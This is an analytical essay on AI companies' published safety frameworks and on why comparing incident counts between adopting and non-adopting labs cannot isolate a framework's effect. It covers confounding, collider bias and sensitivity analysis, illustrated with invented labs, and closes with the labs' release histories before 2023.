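# What comparing AI labs can and cannot show about their safety frameworks

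## What safety frameworks are and which companies have them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026 (Williams and Freund, 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Other developers have not published one.

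A company's safety framework might not be the reason it tests and guards its models. The companies that wrote frameworks may have been more cautious to begin with, and a cautious company would probably take these precautions even without a published policy. To investigate whether frameworks make a difference, one has to know what they contain, how much they differ, and how they could change what a company does.

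### How a threshold works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The developer generally commits to having certain protections in place if a model turns out to have some dangerous capability, and to delaying release or further development if it needs time to build them. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published a primer on the idea in 2024.

The primer's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The developer first defines the dangerous capability as being able to advise a malicious person, interactively, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It then promises to release any model with this capability only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. It also promises to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run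 and modify) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

The hard part is measuring whether a model meets the definition, and so whether the developer's promises apply. The ideal test would give the model to people with no relevant training, give a second group only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group managed to make the weapon. Nobody can run that test, so developers either run a harmless imitation in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model biology questions, which is quick. The questions are easier than the real task, so it is reassuring if a model fails them, but passing proves little about whether it could help someone make the weapon. Testers also have to work to draw out the model's best performance, because a careless test will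 miss an ability that a clever user would find. Some developers allow for error by acting when a model seems close to the threshold.

The promise has already come due. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reserved for models that could help with such weapons. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate models that read what users type and what the main model answers and block dangerous material. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it had no strong argument that the risk was high either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions for similar reasons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, report. (The update belongs to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the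 evidence that governments set in motion at a 2023 summit.)

All three companies had frameworks, which may have led them to add stronger filters after seeing these results. But a company with good biologists on staff and no framework might have done the same.

### From one policy to twelve

In July 2023, before any safety framework existed, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first public promises, a set of voluntary commitments to the White House that carried no legal penalty if broken. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, make it easy for third parties to report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to large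 social problems. The commitments did not require a company to state in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release.

That idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which was pitching it to companies the same year. Anthropic put its policy into effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, Google DeepMind's early framework listed dangerous capabilities and safeguards but, unlike the other two companies' early versions, did not specify which safeguards went with which capability.

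On 21 May 2024, a few days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to write frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, repeats almost all of the White House items and adds that each company would publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and lay out what it would do on reaching one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. The signatories also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion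 to the benefit. The commitments gave nobody the power to check compliance, and on outside scrutiny a company had only to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. At the end of 2025, METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed twelve of them as having a published framework. The other eight had missed the deadline and still had no framework for severe risks. More than half of the twelve frameworks dated from 2025. Calling every company with a framework an "adopter" therefore groups Anthropic, which adopted one before any government had asked, with companies that did so after promising two governments that they would.

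A company without a framework may still have made many other promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Mistral AI, one of the eight, among the signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and records safety pledges that seventeen Chinese companies made through an industry alliance in December 2024.

### What the twelve documents share

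METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine features. The table gives METR's count for each feature and lists the companies whose documents lack it.

| Feature | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
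| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Stated timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Six companies have all nine features: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. Cohere has four. Its framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for stopping anything, and it deals more with matters such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophe. A study that sorts companies only by whether they have a framework would still group Cohere with OpenAI. One of the three features found in every document is a procedure for changing the document.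 METR's count describes the texts of December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and dropped its promise to pause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

Companies that share a row of the table can still mean different things by it. Take the threshold for biological weapons, using the wordings that METR collected:

- Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon.
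- OpenAI asks about meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI and looks at the additional harm to expect.
- Meta's test is how far the model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario.

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends heavily on what it is compared with. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which grows more outdated each year, so a model no better than its rivals could cross OpenAI's threshold. The same model could stay below a threshold that counts only what it alone makes possible. xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, which makes them easy to check, but it is unclear whether those scores reflect anything a weapon-maker would need.

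Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues compare the tiers in their 2026 report. At Meta, a "high" rating means the model is not released, and a "critical" rating means development stops. NVIDIA rates models from one to five, and a five requires a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee, such as the company's own ethics committee.

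### How a framework could change what a company does

Much of the public testimony on how a safety framework works inside a company comes from Anthropic, and a good deal of it from Holden Karnofsky. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes helping METR develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023, joining Anthropic full-time in 2025 to work on its policy, and leading the 2026 rewrite. His account is candid, but it comes from the policy's designer.

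The simplest way a safety framework can work is by committing the company in advance. The company decides what would be too dangerous before it has a finished model and a launch date, when the decision is easier to make. After that, it must either keep to the limit or publicly break it. Karnofsky did not expect these commitments to be unbreakable. He expected companies to work to meet them because it would be embarrassing to miss a standard they had themselves tied to safety.

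How tightly a commitment like this binds a company depends on how easily the company can change it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged several small lapses. One round of tests had finished three days later than the three-month interval allowed. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. This probably shows partly that Anthropic took its rules seriously enough to count the days, and partly that it relaxed a rule as soon as the rule became inconvenient.

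A framework can also help people inside a company who already want more safety argue for it. Making a model hard to jailbreak, that is, to trick into breaking its own rules, takes work from many people. Engineers have to build classifiers into the product and keep their running costs low. Staff have to answer customers whose harmless requests get blocked and decide who deserves an exemption. Partners that offer the model on their own platforms have to run the same classifiers. Most of these people are busy with other things and have their own views about what is dangerous. Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy gave them a common goal and gave one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a reason to press them about it. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without the policy or something very like it.

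That is a rare direct claim about cause, tied to a particular safeguard. It is also an insider's judgement about what the company would have done in circumstances that didn't occur. Karnofsky is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

A threshold can change a company's budget before any model reaches it. A company that expects to cross one in two years knows which protections it will need by then. The Carnegie Endowment's primer quotes Anthropic on how much its security and safety teams had to increase hiring to have a chance of being ready.

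Publishing a policy also exposes a company to outside pressure, because journalists, employees and officials can hold the company to it. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argue that Anthropic's old promise to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to the company's reputation. The pressure can also be legal. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

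Anthropic also hoped to influence its competitors and create a "race to the top". It credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If it is right, some of the framework's effect was on those companies, and comparing them with Anthropic would not show it.

A safety framework may also change nothing about what a company does. The company can write down what its safety team already does, set thresholds that its models are nowhere near, and publish the result because governments and customers like to see one. Vague wording makes this easy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve documents, describes commitments so loose that a reader can hardly predict what a company will decide, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026)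 finds that five leading companies have fuller frameworks than before, but that these still have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

A framework could even be counterproductive. If declaring a threshold crossed would oblige the company to adopt ruinously expensive protections, or to stop, the people who assess the model have a reason to conclude that it has not crossed. Karnofsky reports this kind of pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments as its models approached the higher thresholds. He also worries that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will meet it literally but forget its purpose.

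### What official assessments conclude

The closest thing to an official verdict comes from Bengio and colleagues, who write in the 2026 report that the effectiveness of the frameworks "is uncertain". They call frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use. But most of the documents are recent, companies release little information about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. AI frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. The November 2025 update had already reached the same conclusion about frameworks and technical safeguards taken together. It also reported that, on earlier voluntary pledges, companies had done best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights. That record is discouraging because weight security is one of the things a framework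 most needs to deliver.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the *Second key update* (2025) warns that outsiders will find the commitments difficult to verify. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed independent verification of safety claims among the gaps to fill.

Better verification would show much more about what companies do, but not whether their frameworks caused them to do it. An auditor with full access to a company could establish that it tested a model on schedule, found a dangerous ability and held the model back until the classifiers were ready. The auditor still would not know whether the company would have done the same without a framework.

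## Why a gap between labs is not the effect of a framework

A lab's counterfactual is what it would have done over the same period without its framework. The framework effect is the difference between what the lab did and that counterfactual. If the lab had a framework during that period, nobody can observe the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

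A researcher can try to estimate the effect of a framework by comparing incident counts at labs that have one (the adopters) and labs that don't. The difference equals the framework's effect only if the two groups would have had the same number of incidents had nobody written a framework. There is little reason to expect that, because the labs chose for themselves whether to adopt one.

### Splitting the gap in two

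Suppose each lab has two numbers for a given year, which statisticians call its potential outcomes. Y1 is how many incidents it would have with a framework, and Y0 is how many it would have without one. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) traces the idea to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923, and Holland credits Donald Rubin with first applying it to the study of causation, in 1974.

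A researcher sees Y1 for the adopters and Y0 for everyone else. The observed gap is therefore the adopters' average Y1 minus the other labs' average Y0. Subtracting the adopters' average Y0 and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the gap into two parts:

observed gap = (adopters' Y1 − adopters' Y0) + (adopters' Y0 − other labs' Y0)

The bracket that compares adopters with themselves is the average effect of a framework on the labs that adopted one. The bracket that compares adopters with other labs is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if no lab had a framework. The two brackets add up exactly to the gap, but neither can be calculated separately from the data because both contain the adopters' Y0, which nobody observed.

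The textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* derives the same identity using hospitals as its example. In a 2005 American survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. This is probably because ill people go to hospital, rather than because hospitals make people ill, and the selection bias is probably large enough to hide any good the hospital did.

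For labs, the bias probably makes frameworks look more effective than they are, because cautious companies are presumably more likely to adopt one voluntarily. But a useful framework could look harmful if the labs with the most capable models are the most likely to write frameworks and those models have more ways of going wrong.

### Ten invented labs

In a hypothetical group of ten labs, five are cautious and five are not. A cautious lab has 4 incidents a year without a framework and 3 with one. An uncautious lab has 10 without a framework and 9 with one. A framework therefore prevents one incident a year at any lab. Four of the cautious labs and one of the others adopt a framework.

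| Labs | Number | Incidents without a framework | Incidents with a framework | Incidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious adopters | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cautious non-adopter | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Uncautious adopter | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Uncautious non-adopters | 4 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The adopters average 4.2 incidents and the rest average 8.8, a gap of 4.6. Without their frameworks, the adopters would have averaged 5.2. The frameworks therefore account for 1 of the 4.6, and prior caution accounts for the other 3.6. A newspaper could truthfully report that labs with frameworks have fewer than half as many incidents, but a reader who credited the frameworks with the whole gap would overstate their effect by a factor of 4.6. Even if the frameworks had no effect, the adopters would still average 3.6 fewer incidents than the rest.

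Adding more labs would not remove the effect of caution from the gap. With a thousand labs in the same proportions, the gap would still be 4.6, and 3.6 of it would still be due to caution.

### What to hold constant

The usual remedy is to compare labs that are otherwise similar. A causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow stands for a direct influence, helps to decide which traits the labs should share. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, turned such graphs into a method with exact rules.

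The graph for the ten labs has three points: caution, framework and incidents. One arrow runs from framework to incidents, and we want to know how strong it is. Another runs from caution to framework, because cautious labs are more likely to adopt one. A third runs from caution to incidents, because cautious labs have fewer incidents whether or not they have a framework. Caution is a confounder, a prior trait that affects both whether a lab adopts a framework and how safely it acts. It creates a second route between framework and incidents, which goes backwards along the arrow from caution to framework and then forwards along the arrow from caution to incidents. Pearl calls this a back-door path.

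Holding caution constant closes the path. Among the cautious labs, adopters have 3 incidents and the non-adopter has 4, and among the uncautious labs the numbers are 9 and 10. Both comparisons give the correct effect of the framework, which is one fewer incident. Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, is to adjust for a set of traits that blocks every path that starts with an arrow into the framework, and to leave out anything the framework influences.

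The rule is reliable only if the diagram is correct. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that one thing has no direct influence on another, and incident data usually cannot confirm that. Three other mistakes are easy to make when comparing AI labs.

A gap between labs can reflect reverse causation, in which incidents prompt a lab to write a framework. Suppose a lab has eight incidents in the spring, writes a framework in June in response, and has two more incidents by December. A table of annual totals would list it as an adopter with ten incidents, even though eight came before the framework. Dating the events fixes this part of the problem, because the framework cannot have caused incidents that came before it.

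The spring incidents still matter after the researcher has dated them, because a lab that did badly in spring may also be prone to incidents in autumn. Pearl opens with a similar case from farming. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate against eelworms, and their choice depends on how many worms they had last year, which also predicts how many they will have this year. Like last year's worms, a lab's earlier incidents are one more confounder.

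Adjusting for a mediator, which is something through which the framework works, can hide the framework's effect. Suppose a framework reduces incidents by giving staff permission to report problems early, and a researcher then compares labs whose staff describe an equally open culture today. The labs that adopted frameworks owe part of that culture to them, so holding it constant removes the improvement the researcher set out to find.

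*Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) illustrates the problem with data on about ten million American births. Babies of mothers who smoked were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die within 28 days. Among babies of similar birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. Smoking lowers birth weight by slowing growth in the womb, so adjusting for birth weight may have hidden some of the harm instead of correcting a bias, and we can't tell which from the ratios alone.

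A study comparing labs should adjust for how cautious a lab was before it adopted a framework, because that caution is a confounder, but not for the lab's culture afterward, which is partly a product of the framework. A staff survey taken after adoption mixes the two, and no statistical technique can separate them without some earlier measurement.

**Selecting on a collider.** A collider is something that two other things both influence. Looking only at cases that share it can create a link between those two influences. The course notes *Covariates* retell an example about Hollywood by Felix Elwert and Christopher Winship. If either talent or beauty can make an actor successful, a successful actor who lacks talent must be beautiful, so talent and beauty go together less among successful actors than in the general population.

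Studies of frontier labs look only at companies that succeeded. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of lab: rich or poor, with or without a framework. The framework has no effect on incidents, but it slows development, and poor labs with a framework drop out of the race. Rich labs have 4 incidents a year each, and poor labs have 8. Across all the labs that started, those with and without frameworks both average 6. Among the survivors, every lab with a framework is rich, so that group averages 4, while half of the labs without one are poor, so they still average 6. The difference of 2 incidents a year is entirely due to which labs dropped out.

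If rich labs instead have 8 incidents, because they have more users, and poor labs have 4, the same selection makes the useless framework look harmful. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, stress that researchers need to know the size and direction of this kind of bias before they decide what to control for. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, warn against a common belief that an unrepresentative sample spoils averages but leaves associations more or less intact. (Epidemiologists often call this distortion "selection bias", as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Economists use the phrase for the difference in Y0 between the groups, which is its meaning in the identity above.)

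Adjusting for a trait can bias a comparison even if the trait was measured before the framework was written. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, include an early trait among their "bad controls". A lab's reputation for care could be one. Suppose worried founders write frameworks, good engineers prevent incidents, and both earn a lab a reputation for care. Among labs with equally good reputations, those without worried founders will tend to have better engineers. Adjusting for reputation would then bias the comparison in favor of labs without frameworks.

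### Why adjustment is weak with a dozen labs

Even a researcher who avoids all these mistakes and has the right list of traits needs enough labs of each kind to adjust for them. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) sets out two conditions for adjustment. Among labs with the same traits, whether a lab adopts a framework must be unrelated to its potential outcomes. And labs with any given combination of traits must have some chance of adopting and some chance of not adopting.

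The invented labs barely meet the second condition, because only one cautious non-adopter serves as the comparison for four cautious adopters. If that lab had an unlucky year with 8 incidents instead of 4, the estimated effect for cautious labs would rise from 1 to 5. If it had also adopted a framework, there would be no cautious non-adopter to compare the other four with.

The single uncautious adopter is also the only source of information in the data about how a framework changes an uncautious lab, which a government would want to know before making frameworks compulsory. If caution leads labs to adopt frameworks voluntarily, real data will contain few or no uncautious adopters. A researcher would then have to assume that a framework has the same effect on an uncautious lab as on a cautious one. The effect might be larger, because an uncautious lab has more to fix, or there might be none,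 because the lab would ignore the framework.

Real labs differ in more than caution. Staff, money, products, customers, legal exposure and the power of their models could all affect both adoption and incidents. Sorting labs by just four yes-or-no traits would create sixteen groups, more than the twelve companies with published frameworks. Most groups would be empty, and most of the rest would contain a single lab.

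Regression does not solve this problem. It fills in the combinations that no lab has by assuming that the effects of traits add up in some simple way. Once there are as many traits as labs, a researcher can generally fit every lab's record perfectly, whatever effect they assume the framework has.

Rosenbaum and Rubin compressed the traits into one number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a unit with those traits receives the treatment. This helps greatly in large studies, because people with quite different traits can have similar scores. But researchers have to estimate the score from the same data. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that when traits take many values, the observed share of treated units will be zero or one for most combinations of traits. With a dozen labs, researchers have almost no data for modelling the score.

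### When labs affect each other, and frameworks differ

So far each lab has had two potential outcomes, which assumes that its incidents depend only on its own framework. Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that this fails when one unit's result depends on another's treatment, as could happen "if they compete for resources". AI labs compete for customers and staff, and they read each other's policies. Statisticians call the effect of one lab's framework on another lab's behaviour a spillover. If any lab's framework can affect any other lab, each of the ten labs has 1,024 potential outcomes, one for every pattern of adoption among the ten.

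Suppose the five non-adopters copy the adopters' best precautions, and each has one fewer incident as a result. Their average falls from 8.8 to 7.8. Cautious labs now have 3 incidents each and uncautious labs have 9, whether or not they adopted a framework. A researcher who adjusts perfectly for caution would estimate that frameworks have no effect, although they have prevented ten incidents across the industry. The race to the top that Anthropic hoped to start would be a spillover of this kind.

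Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose the adopters' filters turn away would-be attackers, who go to the other labs and cause one extra incident at each. The gap within each level of caution doubles to 2. But the industry has 70 incidents, as many as if nobody had written a framework, because every incident the adopters avoided happened at another lab instead.

Another difficulty is that published frameworks vary widely in content, and Y1 is a definite number only if "with a framework" means roughly the same thing at each lab. Suppose two of the five invented adopters had strict frameworks that each prevented 2.5 incidents, and the other three had thin ones that prevented none. The average effect would still be 1, but no framework would have that effect, and a law that copied the thin version would prevent no incidents.

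Splitting adopters by the strictness of their documents makes the groups even smaller and reintroduces confounding, since the most cautious labs may write the strictest frameworks. The comparison group is also mixed. Holland insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, and for a company like Mistral AI, the alternative to having its own framework includes having signed the European code of practice. A small gap between such a company and an adopter might mean that frameworks have little effect, or that the code has much the same effect as a framework.

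### What a gap can still support

A researcher who cannot determine the frameworks' effect can still bound it. The only unknown is how many incidents the adopters would have averaged without frameworks. Suppose any lab would have had between 0 and 12. The adopters averaged 4.2, so their frameworks prevented at most 7.8 incidents per lab and caused at most 4.2. A range based only on such limits always includes zero, because the adopters might have had the same average without frameworks.

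Further assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If the adopters were at least as careful as the other labs to begin with, they would have averaged no more than 8.8 incidents without frameworks. The raw gap of 4.6 is then the most the effect could be, though still a poor estimate of it. If frameworks also never cause incidents, the effect is at least zero, but Karnofsky's worry about rules followed only to the letter is a reason to doubt that assumption. Showing a minimum effect above zero requires evidence about the adopters themselves. For example, if a researcher were convinced by their earlier records that they would have had at least 5 incidents each without frameworks, the estimated effect would be at least 0.8 incidents prevented per adopter.

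The bounds are much the same when we know only whether each lab had a serious incident. Suppose four of the five non-adopters had one and two of the five adopters did, so the observed risk is twice as high without a framework. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives Arvid Sjölander's formula for the range of true risk ratios compatible with such data when nothing further is assumed. Here the range is about 0.57 to 4.5, which means that going without a framework might cut the risk by about two fifths, or might more than quadruple it.

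Sensitivity analysis turns the question round and asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the whole gap by itself. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, answer with two ratios. One measures how unevenly the confounder is spread between the groups, and the other how much it multiplies the outcome. Calling them *a* and *b*, the most that the confounder can inflate the observed ratio is

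*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, condensed this into one figure, the E-value. It is the smallest strength that would suffice if the confounder were equally strong on both sides. For an observed ratio RR greater than 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The method began with yes-or-no outcomes, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it works best for them, but Ding and VanderWeele extend it to counts. The invented non-adopters have 8.8 incidents to the adopters' 4.2, a ratio of 2.1, which gives an E-value of about 3.6. A trait could account for the whole gap if it were 3.6 times as common among non-adopters and also multiplied incidents by 3.6, but not if it were weaker in both respects.

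A figure of 3.6 is less reassuring for AI labs than it would be in medicine or the social sciences. In those fields, VanderWeele and Ding observe, twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common, and a variable with effects that large on both the exposure and the outcome is rarer still. Caution at an AI lab is not a typical variable, because it is close to being the reason a company would both volunteer for a framework and have few incidents. In the example, lack of caution is four times as common among non-adopters (four labs in five, against one in five) and multiplies incidents by up to 3 (from 3 to 9 among labs with frameworks). The formula gives 4 × 3 / 6 = 2. Dividing 2.1 by 2 leaves 1.05, so caution can explain nearly all of the gap. The true ratio for the adopters is 5.2 to 4.2, or 1.24, which is above that minimum.

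A much larger ratio is harder to explain by a common cause. In the study of smoking that Ding and VanderWeele reanalyse, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. The E-value is about 21, and it is hard to believe that a gene has that much influence on both, so the comparison counts against Fisher's explanation even though nobody was assigned to smoke. If adopters had a tenth as many incidents as other labs, counted in the same way, prior caution would likewise be a much less plausible explanation.

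An E-value addresses only confounding, so it does not correct for badly measured incidents, distorted samples or selective reporting. Labs that disclose more, for instance, will have more recorded incidents. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend computing an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. That E-value is 1 if the interval includes a ratio of 1, as it often will with ten labs. A low E-value means that the evidence for an effect is weak, not that there is no effect.

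### Designs that do better

People do find out whether policies work. A comparison between labs can't show this because it compares groups that chose their own policies, at one moment, and several study designs avoid that problem. This answers a defender of frameworks who might complain that no policy could pass such a test, since companies always have reasons for their policies, those reasons always matter in other ways, and somebody can always name another confounder.

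Random assignment is the cleanest way to avoid selection bias. In 1962 the Perry preschool project in Michigan assigned 123 young children at random to an intensive programme or a comparison group, and researchers followed them to the age of 27. Cautious families were no more likely than others to get the programme, so selection bias was zero on average. Nobody is likely to assign AI labs this way, and it would not work very well with only ten of them. If five were cautious, about one in five random splits into two equal groups would put at least four of the cautious labs in the same group. But a lab has many more launches than there are labs, and it could choose at random which minor ones get an extra safety review. That would measure the effect of one part of a framework within one lab.

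A law can partly substitute for assigning frameworks to labs at random. If a legal deadline or size threshold determines which labs must have a framework, the requirement doesn't depend on how cautious each lab is. Researchers call this a natural experiment. If the threshold is sharp, they can compare companies just above it with companies just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. The small number of companies is again a limit, since few will be close to any threshold.

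Tracing how a framework works inside a company is also valuable, but confounding can remain a problem. Pearl shows that a mediator can sometimes reveal an effect even when the confounder is unobserved. His example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with a hidden gene that influences both smoking and cancer. The method requires, among other things, that the gene affect tar only through smoking. In a lab, the equivalent of tar might be the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Caution might well lead a lab to install them without any framework, so the condition fails. Internal records showing that staff had rejected the classifiers until the framework required them would be better evidence.

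Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that adopted frameworks with the change in a group that did not. Before any frameworks existed, the five future adopters averaged 5.2 incidents and the other five averaged 8.8. Afterwards the averages were 4.2 and 8.8. The adopters' average fell by 1 and the others' did not change, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 1 incident. This is correct, and the researcher did not have to measure caution to get it. However, the researcher needs records from before the labs had frameworks. The estimate is also reliable only if the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without frameworks, which is doubtful if the cautious labs were already hiring safety staff faster than the rest.

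## How the labs differed before they had frameworks

Anthropic put the first safety framework into effect in September 2023. No framework could have affected what labs did before then, so their earlier conduct can help show whether prior caution is a confounder. It is one, at least for the first companies to adopt frameworks, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both already held models back for months. But OpenAI was careful with one product and hasty with another in the same winter, so a researcher can't treat caution as a fixed trait of a company and hold it constant.

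### Models held back before 2023

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it and released a much smaller model instead. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the company's worries, including fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones with partners in AI and security. It released the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that OpenAI spaced out the releases to leave time for studying risks and benefits as the models grew.

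Nobody had required OpenAI to do this. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. But it pointed to its Charter, a statement of principles from the year before, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. So OpenAI already had a written policy of sorts in 2019, though one without thresholds.

Other developers were cautious that year too. OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. None of these organisations is among the twelve companies with published frameworks. They may have been following OpenAI's lead, as OpenAI wanted. When it published the full model,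 OpenAI described the staged release as a test case for other developers.

OpenAI next waited a long time before launching GPT-4, in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company had been working on the model and its deployment plan since early August 2022 "to prepare for a safer launch". Experts in particular fields helped evaluate the model. OpenAI then retrained it to refuse harmful requests and improved its systems for detecting abusive users. Today's frameworks call for much the same work, but OpenAI had no framework until nine months after the launch.

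But some of those seven months went into improving the product. Fortune (2023) reported that Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, described about six months of fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner a careless company would have launched.

In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* contrasts these releases with the company's stated wish to let society adapt gradually. Microsoft later confirmed that the Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4, so the public was using the model weeks before its official launch.

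Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022, but kept it for safety research and did not release Claude until March 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay from the same month, explains that the company was now willing to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another reason for the delay. According to NDTV, he said that an early release could have pushed other companies into launching models without proper safety checks, and that Anthropic lost its lead in the market by waiting. Both explanations come from Anthropic, which was advertising itself as the safe choice by the time Amodei gave his.

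The 2023 essay also contains the best evidence that caution came before the framework. Six months before its framework took effect, Anthropic announced in the essay that it planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. This supports the arrow from caution to framework in the causal graph. It also makes it harder to choose a start date for a before-and-after comparison, since Anthropic's staff were presumably preparing for the rules before they took effect.

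A less flattering explanation is that labs withhold models for publicity. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes seven years of "scare, hype, release". The publicity explanation fits GPT-2, which OpenAI announced with hand-picked samples of its writing, better than it fits Claude. Withholding Claude meant giving up customers for most of a year, which would be an expensive way to get attention.

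Most of this evidence compares future adopters with one another. Estimating selection bias also requires knowing how the future non-adopters behaved. Two of the best known, Mistral AI and DeepSeek, were new companies in 2023, so they have no earlier release record.

### The split that produced Anthropic

OpenAI's conduct in 2019 is a poor guide to what it would have done in 2023, because some of the people responsible had left. Seven people signed the GPT-2 announcement, and three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic with other former colleagues.

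The explanations Anthropic's founders give for starting the company have changed over time. In March 2022, well before any framework, Daniela Amodei said they wanted to bring the group together for a focused research bet on steerable, interpretable and reliable systems, according to a transcript in Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*. In September 2023, Dario Amodei told Fortune that the group had believed two things more strongly than most people at OpenAI did: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values.

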